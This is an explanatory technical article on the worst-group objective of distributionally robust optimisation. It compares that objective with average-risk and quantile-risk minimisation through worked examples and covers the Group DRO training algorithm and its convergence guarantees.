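# Training for the worst domain: the worst-group objective of distributionally robust optimisation and its relation to quantile risk minimisation

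## Several training domains and one predictor: the choice of what to minimise

In machine learning, distributionally robust optimisation fits a model to the least favourable of several data distributions, whereas ordinary training fits it to the single distribution behind the pooled training data. Versions of the approach differ mainly in where the distributions come from. In the simplest version, each distribution corresponds to a known source of data, such as a hospital that contributes scans or a camera in a wildlife survey. Training then tries to minimise the model's loss on the source where that loss is highest. One alternative is to minimise the average loss over the sources, which is close to what most people do. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues proposed a third option in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), which is to minimise a chosen quantile of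 the losses. These three objectives can produce quite different models from the same data.

### Domains and domain risk

A camera trap is a camera fixed at one spot in the wild that takes pictures when triggered by heat or motion. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) took photographs from twenty camera traps in the American Southwest and trained an image classifier on those from ten of them. It misclassified 19.06% of animal photographs taken at those ten locations on days outside the training data, and 41.04% of those taken at nine new locations. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error rate at the new locations was still more than twice as high. The overall mix of species was similar in the two sets, so Beery and colleagues think it probably does not explain the gap. Presumably the classifier had learned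 something about the ten backgrounds along with the animals.

Each location here is a *domain*: one source or condition of data collection, with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Write $P^e$ for the distribution of domain $e$, $f$ for the predictor and $\ell$ for the loss. The *domain risk* is the expected loss of the predictor on that domain:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P^e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

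The risk for trap $e$ is the predictor's average loss over many photographs drawn from that trap with their labels. For classification, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the correct label. A confident mistake therefore has a much larger loss than a hesitant one, and a risk, unlike an error rate, can exceed 1.

We can't observe $R^e(f)$ directly, so we estimate it by the average loss over the examples from domain $e$. The number of examples can vary greatly between domains. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic changes between training and test data, includes a larger camera-trap collection called iWildCam. Each trap in it contributed between 1 and 8,494 images, with a median of 194. The loss on a single image is a very unreliable estimate of a domain's risk.

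### Unseen domains and known subgroups

An ecologist usually wants a classifier that works on a new camera that has no labelled photographs yet. This is domain generalisation, which *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) defines as learning a predictor that performs well on some unseen test domain. Training uses no data from the test domain, whereas in the related problem of domain adaptation it can use unlabelled data from that domain.

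The new domain must therefore be related to the old ones. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) treats the training distributions as a set of tasks and seeks a method that carries over to a further task. Eastwood and colleagues make the link explicit by assuming that training and test domains are all random draws from one distribution over domains. How well this assumption holds depends on how the domains were chosen. For iWildCam, Koh and colleagues split the camera traps at random, with 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing, so the assumption holds there about as well as it ever does.

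In Koh and colleagues' hospital data, the task is to spot tumour tissue in small patches of microscope slides from five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals are used for training and a fourth for validation. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth as the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. Average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% on the fifth. The drop does not seem to be due to intrinsically harder patches, since adding just one of the fifth hospital's ten slides to the training data raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. But the test hospital was not chosen at random, and three training hospitals would be little evidence about the range of possible hospitals anyway.

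The worst-case objective also serves a second purpose, which looks the same on paper. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. That makes four groups, and they are far from equal: of 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on average over the test set and 60.0% on its worst group. Nobody here is worried about a fifth kind of picture. The four groups are known in advance and will all turn up again, and what may change is their proportions. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift. (Some problems are a mixture: in their satellite images, the regions of the world are the same at training and at test time, but the years are new.)

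The word "worst" means different things for the two purposes. With known subgroups, the list is complete, so the largest group risk is the worst case, up to estimation error. With unseen domains, the largest risk over the training domains is only the worst of a sample, and the next domain may be worse. The ideal would be to minimise the largest risk over all possible domains, but Eastwood and colleagues note that this is impossible from a finite set of training domains unless one restricts how domains may differ. Results on the WILDS datasets also reflect this distinction. Group DRO, the training method that Sagawa and colleagues use for subgroups, beat average-loss training on the one pure subgroup dataset and on none of the other nine.

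### Four summaries of a list of risks

One predictor has to serve all the training domains, and it will rarely be the best available on each. *Federated Learning with Superquantile Aggregation for Heterogeneous Data* (Pillutla, Laguel and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for models that many phones or other client devices train together without sharing their data. A single model cannot perform well on every client at once, so the usual approach is to combine the clients' losses into one number and minimise it, and there are several reasonable ways to combine them.

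Suppose a predictor has risks of 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90 on five training domains. Its *risk distribution* is the distribution of its risk on a randomly drawn domain. The true risk distribution covers all the domains that might occur. The simplest estimate of it gives each of the five observed risks probability 1/5, and all the figures below use that estimate.

The **mean** is 2.00/5 = 0.40. Minimising it is empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with every domain weighted equally. ERM usually pools all the examples, which weights each domain by its size. On iWildCam, a camera trap with 8,494 images would count about 44 times as much as one with the median 194. Below, ERM means the equal-weight version unless stated otherwise.

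The **α-quantile** is the smallest level that the domain risk stays at or below with probability at least α:

$$Q(\alpha) = \min\{t : \Pr(R \le t) \ge \alpha\}.$$

For α = 0.5 the quantile is the median, 0.30, because a level of 0.25 covers only two of the five domains and 0.30 covers three. The 0.8-quantile is 0.35, because that level covers exactly four of the five. For any α above 0.8 the quantile is 0.90. With so few domains, the quantile jumps as α increases. EQRM, the algorithm of Eastwood and colleagues, smooths out these jumps.

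The **superquantile**, also known as conditional value-at-risk, is the mean risk over the worst 1 − α share of domains. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, a survey of such measures, writes it as the quantile plus a term for whatever lies above it:

$$\bar Q(\alpha) = Q(\alpha) + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\, R - Q(\alpha)\}\big].$$

At α = 0.6 the worst 40% is two domains, and their mean is (0.35 + 0.90)/2 = 0.625. The formula gives the same value. The 0.6-quantile is 0.30 and the average excess over it is (0.05 + 0.60)/5 = 0.13, so the result is 0.30 + 0.13/0.4 = 0.625. When the share is not a whole number of domains, the last one counts in part, so at α = 0.5 the worst two and a half domains give (0.90 + 0.35 + 0.15)/2.5 = 0.56.

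The **maximum** is 0.90, the risk on the fifth domain. Minimising it gives the worst-group objective.

The superquantile moves from the mean to the maximum as α increases. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) gives an equivalent formula that shows this. The superquantile is the largest weighted average of the $m$ domain risks when the weights are non-negative, sum to one and are each at most $1/((1-\alpha)m)$. With five domains and α = 0, the cap is 1/5, so all weights are equal and the result is the mean. At α = 0.6 the cap is 1/2, so the two worst domains share all the weight. At α = 0.8 the cap is 1, so the worst domain gets all the weight. The superquantile is easy to confuse with the quantile, since both depend on an α and concern the upper end of the list, but the 0.8-superquantile of the same five risks is already the maximum, 0.90, while their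 0.8-quantile is 0.35.

### What the choice changes

Now put a second predictor next to the first, with a risk of 0.45 on all five domains.

| Summary | Uneven predictor | Flat predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Median (0.5-quantile) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.8-quantile | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 0.6-superquantile (mean of the worst two) | 0.625 | 0.45 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.45 |

Minimising the mean or either quantile selects the uneven predictor, while minimising the superquantile or the maximum selects the flat one, which halves the risk on the fifth domain but has a higher risk on the other four. I don't think the table can settle which choice is right, because it doesn't show why the risk on the fifth domain is 0.90.

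A hospital with difficult patients is a reason to choose the flat predictor, but a camera with scrambled labels is not.

Five domains at 0.40 each would also have a mean of 0.40, so the mean can be good even when the predictor fails on one domain. Real risk distributions can be just as lopsided as the invented one. When Eastwood and colleagues measured an ERM classifier on the 48 test traps of iWildCam, its mean risk was 1.31 and its median 0.76, but its 0.75-quantile was 2.25 and its risk on the worst trap was 5.25. The mean alone doesn't show that the risk was about 2.25 or higher on a quarter of the traps.

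The maximum has the opposite defect of ignoring every risk except the largest. In the five-domain example, the first four risks could all rise to 0.89 and the maximum would still be 0.90. It also ignores how probable each domain is, so Royset considers it most suitable when there is little information from which to build a probability distribution. Eastwood and colleagues object that predictors fitted to the worst case tend to be too conservative, because worst cases are unlikely in practice. That objection is stronger for unseen domains than for known subgroups, where the worst group may be people who will certainly use the system.

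A quantile depends on how many domains have risks above it, but not on how large those risks are. If the fifth risk rose from 0.90 to 9.00, the mean would rise from 0.40 to 2.02, while the median and the 0.8-quantile would not change. Royset considers this a fault and gives an example of two decisions with the same mean loss and the same standard deviation. The first has a slightly lower 0.8-quantile (0.106 against 0.122), although its loss can reach 1 and the second's never exceeds 1/3. The 0.8-superquantile is lower for the second decision (0.230 against 0.404). This is a strong argument against quantiles for an engineer who must survive the bad outcome. It is weaker when the extreme value may come from a broken camera, because the quantile's insensitivity to that value then protects against bad data.

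Eastwood and colleagues present α as a setting that runs from the typical domain at 0.5 to the worst case at 1, so the quantile and the maximum seem to differ only in the value of α. Even a small change in α can matter a lot, however. In the five-domain example, the quantile is 0.35 at α = 0.8 and 0.90 just above it. When does minimising a quantile select the same predictor as minimising the maximum? What happens to each choice when one training domain has a far higher risk than all the others?

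## Writing down the worst-group objective and knowing what its solution guarantees

A comparison between the maximum and a quantile needs the maximum in exact form. Let $f$ range over every predictor that the model can represent, and number the training domains from 1 to $m$. The worst-group objective is

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \{1,\dots,m\}} R^e(f).$$

For a fixed predictor, the maximum is the largest of its $m$ risks, and we then minimise over predictors by comparing them on that number alone. To make the argument easier to follow, we assume for now that we know the true risks and not just estimates of them.

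### The same maximum over mixtures

Suppose that examples come from a *mixture* of the training domains. To draw one, pick a domain at random, with probability $q_e$ for domain $e$, and then pick an example from that domain. The probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, and the resulting distribution is $P_q = \sum_e q_e P^e$. The expected loss under $P_q$ is an average of the domain averages:

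$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] = \sum_{e} q_e R^e(f).$$

That is all it means for expected loss to be linear in the distribution. A weighted average can't exceed the largest of its terms, and it equals the largest when that term has all the weight. Hence

$$\max_{q} \sum_{e} q_e R^e(f) = \max_{e} R^e(f).$$

In the five-domain example, the uneven predictor has a risk of 0.40 under equal weights. Giving the fifth domain half the weight and splitting the rest equally among the other four raises the risk to about 0.59, and no choice of weights raises it above 0.90. Sagawa and colleagues start from the left-hand side. They take all mixtures of their groups as the *uncertainty set*, the set of distributions that the worst case ranges over, and then reduce the worst case to a maximum over the groups.

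If a predictor's largest risk over the training domains is 0.45, its risk is at most 0.45 on every mixture of those domains. The solution of the worst-group problem has the lowest such bound of any predictor. For known subgroups, as in Waterbirds, this is more or less the guarantee one would want.

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, address a similar problem with models that many phones train together. Whether a phone takes part in training can depend on whether it is charging or online, so the mix of users in the training data may differ from the mix who will use the model. They therefore optimise the model for any mixture of the phones' data distributions.

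With finite data, the guarantee holds only up to estimation error, and the smallest domain can weaken it for all domains. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) points out that the error bound of Mohri and colleagues depends on the smallest number of examples that any client holds. A phone typically has only a few hundred, which makes the bound loose, so the paper pools clients into larger domains.

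### Domains outside the mixtures

A mixture contains only examples that some training domain could have produced. Suppose one hospital's slides are reddish and another's are bluish. A mixture of the two contains reddish and bluish slides, but no purple ones. A third hospital with purple slides is therefore outside the set of mixtures, even though purple seems to lie between the two colours, and the inequality does not bound the risk there.

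Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, simulate a case in which the worst-group objective selects a classifier that does badly in the target domain. This classifier uses a feature that is nearly free of noise in both source domains but very noisy in the target. Its error is 1% and 4% on the sources and 49% on the target. Another classifier uses a feature whose mechanism is the same in every domain, and its error is 3% and 5% on the sources and 4% on the target. The objective selects the first classifier because its worst source error is 4%, compared with 5% for the second.

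Their remedy is to add assumptions through a causal diagram, in which the user marks the mechanisms that may differ between domains. An algorithm then looks for the highest target risk compatible with the diagram and the source data. This bound can cover domains outside the mixtures, but it depends on the diagram being correct, and diagrams for photographs or text would probably be hard to draw with much confidence.

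Sometimes the guarantee reaches further than mixtures without any causal assumptions. Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, apply the worst-case idea to principal component analysis, which summarises data by a few directions that capture as much of the variance as possible. The variance along a direction depends on the data only through the covariance matrix. The guarantee therefore covers every target domain whose covariance is a weighted average of the source covariances, even if the distributions differ in other ways. (Linear regression with squared loss has the same property, because its risk depends only on the second moments of inputs and labels.)

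In their two-domain example, the best single direction for the pooled data captures 45% of the pooled variance but none of the variance in one domain. The worst-case solution captures 36% of the variance in each domain, and therefore 36% for any weighted average of the two covariances.

Fries and colleagues also tried a variant that compares each region with the best approximation for that region alone. They tested it on measurements of carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy exchange from different regions of the world. Over 20 splits into source and target regions, it improved worst-case explained variance over pooling by a median of 25.6% on the source regions and 16.6% on the target regions, but average performance on the source regions fell by a median of 7.5%. The improvement on target regions is encouraging, but the theorem guarantees it only for regions whose normalised covariances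 lie among the weighted averages.

A domain can also be missing because nobody thought to label it. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, compare the worst-group objective with ERM, here weighted by each group's share of the population. They prove that there is always at least one group for which, if it is omitted, either the ERM predictor already minimises the maximum risk over the remaining groups, or some predictor that minimises this maximum has a higher risk on the omitted group than the ERM predictor does.

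Two groups, A and B, are enough to illustrate the reason. If we leave out A, we minimise the risk on B alone. If this brings B's risk below its level under ERM, A's risk must rise, because ERM already had the lowest possible weighted average. The result is weak, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, because it shows only that such a group exists, not that every omitted group suffers. Still, it is a reason not to assume that robustness over the labelled groups carries over to the others.

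### The weighted average behind the maximum

The worst-group objective turns out to be closer to ordinary training than it looks. To see why, introduce a ceiling $L$ on the risks and lower it as far as possible:

$$\min_{f,\,L} \; L \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(f) \le L \ \text{ for every } e.$$

The ceiling can fall only until it meets the largest risk, so this is the same problem. Now attach a multiplier $\lambda_e \ge 0$ to each constraint and form the Lagrangian, which combines the goal and the constraints in one expression:

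$$L + \sum_e \lambda_e \big(R^e(f) - L\big).$$

At the solution $f^*$, the derivative with respect to $L$ must be zero, which gives $\sum_e \lambda_e = 1$. The multipliers are therefore a set of weights on the domains. The derivative with respect to the predictor's parameters must also be zero:

$$\sum_e \lambda_e \nabla R^e(f^*) = 0.$$

Any domain whose risk is strictly below the ceiling has $\lambda_e = 0$.

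If the risks are convex functions of the parameters, as in linear regression with squared loss, a zero gradient means a global minimum, so $f^*$ also minimises the weighted average $\sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f)$. If the weights were known in advance, weighted ERM would give the same predictor, provided the weighted average has only one minimiser. They aren't known in advance, so the algorithm has to find them during training.

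Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, state the result without assuming convexity. If the risks are differentiable and the constraints satisfy a technical qualification condition, the minimiser of the worst-group objective is a stationary point of some weighted sum of the domain risks. The gradient of that sum is zero there, but the point need not be a minimum. They also allow a separate constant baseline to be subtracted from each domain's risk.

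Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, remove the qualification condition and need only a local minimum. They argue geometrically that if no weighted average of the domain gradients at the solution is zero, some direction lowers every domain's risk at once. A small step in that direction would also lower the maximum, so the solution could not be a local minimum.

The worst-group solution can be a stationary point of a weighted average of the costs without being a minimum of it. Słowik and Bottou give two cost functions of a single parameter $w$, $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, each with a small multiple of $w^2$ added. The larger of the two is smallest at $w=0$, where both are about 0.76. Only equal weights make the gradient of the weighted average zero there, but the equally weighted average has a local *maximum* at that point. Ignoring the small added term, this average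 falls from 0.76 to about 0.12 as $w$ goes from 0 to 2, while the larger cost rises to nearly 1. Weighted ERM would therefore move away from the worst-group solution whatever the weights.

Słowik and Bottou doubt that this happens much in large neural networks, because the loss surface along the training path tends to be nearly flat apart from a few directions that curve upwards. They also show that the usual algorithms for the worst-group objective can't find solutions of this kind. They conclude that in practice, running such an algorithm differs little from minimising the average loss on a well-chosen mixture. The argument about flatness is informal, but the result about the algorithms makes the conclusion fairly convincing.

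It follows that, in the convex case, the objective can only find predictors that some weighting of the training domains would also find. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a regression problem. The label $Y$ is its cause $X_1$ plus noise, and another variable $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ each have variance 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ holds in every domain they consider, but $X_2$ may change arbitrarily in a new one.

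Every weighting of the two training domains gives $X_2$ a coefficient between 10/11 and 20/21 (about 0.91 to 0.95). The worst-group solution uses the upper end of that range, because the domain with variance 20 has the higher risk under any reasonable predictor. Its risks in the two domains are about 0.93 and 0.95. The predictor that uses only $X_1$ has risks of 10 and 20, so it minimises neither the ERM objective nor the worst-group objective. But if a new domain fixes $X_2$ at a million, a change that Arjovsky and colleagues allow, the predictor that uses only $X_1$ is unaffected, while the worst-group solution is off by nearly a million.

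### Equal risks, or one domain alone

A domain is *active* if its risk equals the ceiling at the solution. The others have zero weight, and small changes in their data don't change the solution. A toy problem shows how the active domains share the weight. A predictor must give the same number $\theta$ for every input, and the loss is squared error. Every label in domain A is 0, and the labels in domain B have mean 1 and variance $v$. The risk is $\theta^2$ in A and $(\theta-1)^2 + v$ in B, and the worst-group solution depends on $v$ as follows.

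| Variance $v$ in B | Solution $\theta$ | Risk on A | Risk on B | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

In every row, ERM gives $\theta = 0.5$ and the best prediction for B alone is 1. No predictor can remove the variance of B's labels, yet the worst-group solution moves towards 1 as B gets noisier. The two groups have equal risk at the solution until $v$ reaches 1. Beyond that, the solution minimises B's risk alone.

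We can check whether one domain alone determines the solution by training a predictor for that domain only and computing its risk on all the others. If the risk is still highest on that domain, the predictor solves the worst-group problem, because any other predictor would have at least as high a risk there. If the risks are convex and the check fails for every domain, at least two domains must tie for the highest risk at the solution.

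Mohri and colleagues give a two-client example that passes the check, although they use it for a different purpose. All inputs are identical, and the label is always 1 for one client and a fair coin flip for the other. With equal weights, ERM gives label 1 a probability of 3/4, and the cross-entropy risks are 0.29 on the predictable client and 0.84 on the coin-flip client. The worst-group solution gives label 1 a probability of 1/2, so both risks are 0.69.

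Mohri and colleagues use the example to show that ERM's worst-case loss can exceed the best possible one by a constant, $\log(2/\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.14$, even with unlimited data. But the predictor that closes this gap is no better than guessing for the client whose labels were perfectly predictable. It raises that client's risk by 0.41 and lowers the other client's by 0.14.

The exchange can be much more favourable. Słowik and Bottou trained a linear classifier on a majority and a minority population that need different decision boundaries. ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, and the worst-group objective gave 83% and 82%. They report that average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but this average weights the two populations equally. If the majority makes up more than about 63% of the people, the second classifier makes more mistakes overall, though many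 would still prefer it.

The worst-group risk can't be lower than the lowest risk that a predictor trained only for the hardest domain can attain there. Słowik and Bottou therefore advise training for each subpopulation separately first. If those results are unacceptable, the worst-group objective can't improve on them, and the first step is to find out whether the problem lies in the data or the model.

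### Mixtures compared with balls around the data

Much of the literature on distributionally robust optimisation uses a different uncertainty set, which needs no domain labels. This set is a ball containing every distribution within a chosen radius of one distribution, usually that of the pooled training data. The radius sets the amount of protection.

The effect depends on the choice of distance. An *f-divergence*, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcomes. An f-divergence ball around a finite dataset normally contains only reweighted versions of the dataset, so the worst case puts more weight on individual examples with high loss. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein ball therefore also contains distributions that include slightly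 altered examples not in the dataset.

The radius is hard to choose. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, derive a bound on the excess loss of Wasserstein-robust training in a new environment. As the radius grows, one term shrinks because the ball comes closer to the new distribution, and another grows because training becomes more conservative. The best radius therefore depends on how far the new environment is from the old one, which is usually unknown.

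The training domains, rather than a radius, determine the size of a set of mixtures, and they can lie arbitrarily far apart. If the full set seems too large, one can restrict the mixture weights, as Mohri and colleagues allow and as the superquantile does by capping them.

Sagawa and colleagues chose groups over divergence balls because a ball can include implausible distributions and make the model too pessimistic. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) supports their choice with an experiment that compared ERM with two kinds of robust training on eight classification datasets. One kind let the adversary reweight individual examples, and the other let it change only the class proportions.

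On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the ordinary risk was 0.35 for ERM, 0.59 with the example-level adversary and 0.45 with the class-level one. Under the worst change in class proportions, the figures were 0.49, 0.73 and 0.47. Class-level training had the lowest risk under such changes on all eight datasets, though on some by very little. Example-level training did worse than ERM on six of them. On one two-class dataset its risk was 0.69 by every measure, which is the cross-entropy of a classifier that always gives both classes equal probability, apparently because training against such a broad range of changes left no usable signal. The comparison favours the class-level method, since the test changed the class proportions and that method is trained against such changes, but anyone with reliable domain labels is in a similar position.

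### Where the objective came from

Choosing the option with the best worst case is much older than machine learning. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, cite Abraham Wald's 1945 work on decision theory and Peter Huber's 1964 work on robust statistics. They studied linear regression with coefficients that vary between groups. They considered minimising the largest residual variance, which is the worst-group objective for squared loss with the label noise removed, but preferred to maximise the smallest *explained* variance, which amounts to subtracting a baseline from each group's risk.

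Their reason was that a rare additional group can move the residual-variance solution a long way. In one example, one coefficient is always 1 and the other ranges from −4 to 6. Minimising the largest residual variance sets the varying coefficient to the midpoint, 1. If the range extended to 16, the midpoint would move to 6. Their *maximin effect* sets it to 0 in both cases, because the coefficient is positive in some groups and negative in others.

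Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the maximin effect is also a mixture: it is the point closest to zero among all weighted averages of the groups' coefficient vectors. *Magging* (2014) accordingly computes it as a weighted average of separate group estimates. *Statistical Inference for Maximin Effects* (2020) gives a short proof of a closely related result by replacing the groups with all their weighted averages and then exchanging the maximum and the minimum.

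Sagawa and colleagues credit the version with labelled groups to Hu and colleagues and to a 2019 paper by Oren and colleagues on generative models. Sagawa and colleagues applied the objective to neural networks that can fit their training data perfectly, while earlier work had mostly dealt with models that can't. A network with zero loss on every training example minimises both the mean and the maximum, so the training objective alone no longer distinguishes the two.

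## Training with the worst-group objective

In the convex case, the worst-group solution also minimises a weighted average of the domain risks, but the right weights depend on the solution. Group DRO, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues, therefore updates the weights and the predictor together, adjusting the weights to raise the weighted average risk and the predictor's parameters to lower it.

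### One step of the algorithm

Group DRO maintains the predictor's parameters $\theta$ and a weight $q_e$ for each training domain, normally $1/m$ at the start. Each step goes as follows.

1. Draw a domain $e$ at random, with equal probability for each, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the predictor's loss $\ell$ on that example.
3. Multiply $q_e$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is the step size for the weights.
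4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Take a gradient step scaled by the new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_e \nabla \ell$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the ordinary learning rate.

A domain with high losses gains weight whenever the algorithm draws an example from it, so later examples from it move the parameters further. Apart from normalisation, a domain's weight is the exponential of $\eta_q$ times the sum of all losses recorded on it. With a small step size, noise in individual losses therefore largely averages out. The method adds little computation, and Sagawa and colleagues report a running time within 5% of ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

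The five-domain example shows how quickly the weights can move. Suppose the risks stay fixed at 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.90, $\eta_q = 1$, and all five weights are updated at every step. After one step the fifth weight is $e^{0.9}$ divided by the sum of the five exponentials, or 2.46/7.73 = 0.32.

| Updates | Weight of the 0.90 domain | Weighted average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
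| 1 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The weighted average starts at the mean, which is the ERM objective, and ends close to the maximum. In real training the risks change too. As the fifth domain gains weight, the gradient steps lower its risk, but the model may do worse on the other four. If another domain's risk comes to equal the fifth's, the two then gain weight at the same rate and share it. If none does, the fifth domain's weight keeps growing towards 1.

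### Step size, sampling and batches

With $\eta_q = 0$ the weights stay equal and the algorithm is ERM. With a very large $\eta_q$, nearly all the weight goes to whichever domain looks worst at the moment. An earlier method by Oren and colleagues similarly picked the group with the highest average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings.

If the risks are fixed, the weights depend only on the product of the step size and the number of updates, so a step size of 0.1 would take 100 updates to reach the last row of the table. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) used a step size of 0.1 for Group DRO throughout *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. The step size matters most when a risk is very high. At a risk of 5.25, the ERM classifier's risk on its worst iWildCam test trap, one update multiplies a weight by 191 with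 a step size of 1 and by 1.7 with a step size of 0.1.

*STaR-DRO* (2026) describes how group weights can be uniform, selective or over-concentrated, and adds safeguards against over-concentration. It smooths the losses over time before updating the weights. It then counts only the part of a group's weight above the equal share as extra emphasis, up to a limit, so easy groups keep their normal influence on training.

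When domains differ in size, drawing them equally often repeats the examples in smaller domains more. Over 4,795 draws, as many as there are images in the Waterbirds training set, the algorithm would use each of the 56 images of waterbirds on land about 21 times, which makes them easy for a large network to memorise.

In practice, people train on batches of examples. *CTC-DRO* (2025), a paper on multilingual speech recognition, describes the batch version, which averages each group's losses within the batch, updates each group's weight with that average, and takes one gradient step on the weighted sum. Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 images or 32 sentence pairs. Increasing the text batches from 8 to 32 made training less noisy.

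If batches come from the pooled data, a small group may have few or no examples in a batch. In Waterbirds, about 22% of such batches of 128 would contain no waterbird on land, and in a batch with only one, that image would receive its group's entire weight. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021) argues that averaging each group's losses within the batch gives examples from large groups too little weight. The paper instead multiplies each example's loss by its group's current weight, divides by the group's share of the training data, and averages over the whole batch, which gives an unbiased gradient.

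### What the convergence results promise

Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap, after $T$ steps, between the largest domain risk of the trained predictor and the smallest largest risk that any predictor can reach. Sagawa and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \le 2m\sqrt{\frac{10K}{T}}, \qquad \text{where } K = (B_\Theta B_\nabla)^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m.$$

$B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameter vector, the gradient and the loss. The loss must be non-negative and convex in the parameters, and the parameters must lie in a convex set. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. The result applies to the average of the parameter vectors from all the steps, but people who train neural networks usually keep the parameters from a single step, often the one that did best on validation data.

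The factor $m$ in front is a serious drawback. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, trace it to how the algorithm samples domains. An example from one random domain gives information about only one of the $m$ risks, so an unbiased estimate of the whole list must multiply that loss by $m$ and enter zero for the others, which gives the estimate high variance.

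Zhang and colleagues instead draw one example from every domain at each step. The total number of examples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ then grows as $m \log m/\varepsilon^2$ rather than $m^2 \log m/\varepsilon^2$, and every method needs at least on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$. With five domains, all constants equal to 1 and a target error of 0.1, the two bounds are about 52,000 and 261,000 examples. Real problems probably need far fewer, but the bounds differ by a factor equal to the number of domains, which would be 243 for the camera traps in iWildCam's training set.

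A second version needs only one example per step. It picks a domain with probability proportional to its current weight, then updates the weights with a method for *bandit* problems, in which the learner sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The total number of examples is of the same order as in the first version.

Zhang and colleagues also rescale the risks and take larger batches from larger domains, so that one small domain loosens the guarantees for the others less. If the smallest domain has 100 examples, the guarantee for any domain with up to 10,000 examples is then nearly as tight as if the model had been trained on that domain alone.

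All of these methods treat each example as a fresh draw. With a fixed training set, one can occasionally compute the full gradient and use it to correct the noisy gradients in between. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) does this with computation that grows as $m\sqrt{\bar n \log m}/\varepsilon$, where $\bar n$ is the average number of examples per domain. It needs less computation than the methods above when $\varepsilon$ is below roughly $\sqrt{\log m/\bar n}$, ignoring constants, or about 0.04 for five domains of 1,000 examples each. The sampling error in the domain risks is also of this order, so the extra precision probably does little for performance on new data.

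More specialised methods have appeared in 2026. For linear regression with squared loss, Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, solve a series of ordinary least-squares problems whose number grows at most as the cube root of the number of groups, up to logarithmic factors. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, study workers who train together without a central server. Their guarantee covers each worker's own model, with an error that shrinks as $\sqrt{\log m/T}$, whereas earlier guarantees covered an average model that no worker holds.

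None of this applies to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The closest result so far concerns a single neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function such as $\max\{0,t\}$. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) allow the labels to contain arbitrary noise. Write $w_*$ for the weights of the best neuron under the worst-group objective and $\mathrm{OPT}$ for its squared loss on its worst group. Their algorithm finds weights $\hat w$ such that, with high probability,

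$$\|\hat w - w_*\|^2 \le C \cdot \mathrm{OPT} + \varepsilon$$

for some constant $C > 1$. The inputs in every group must be well spread in all directions and must rarely take extreme values. With $d$ inputs, the algorithm needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples per group, up to logarithmic factors, which is about the best known rate for convex problems.

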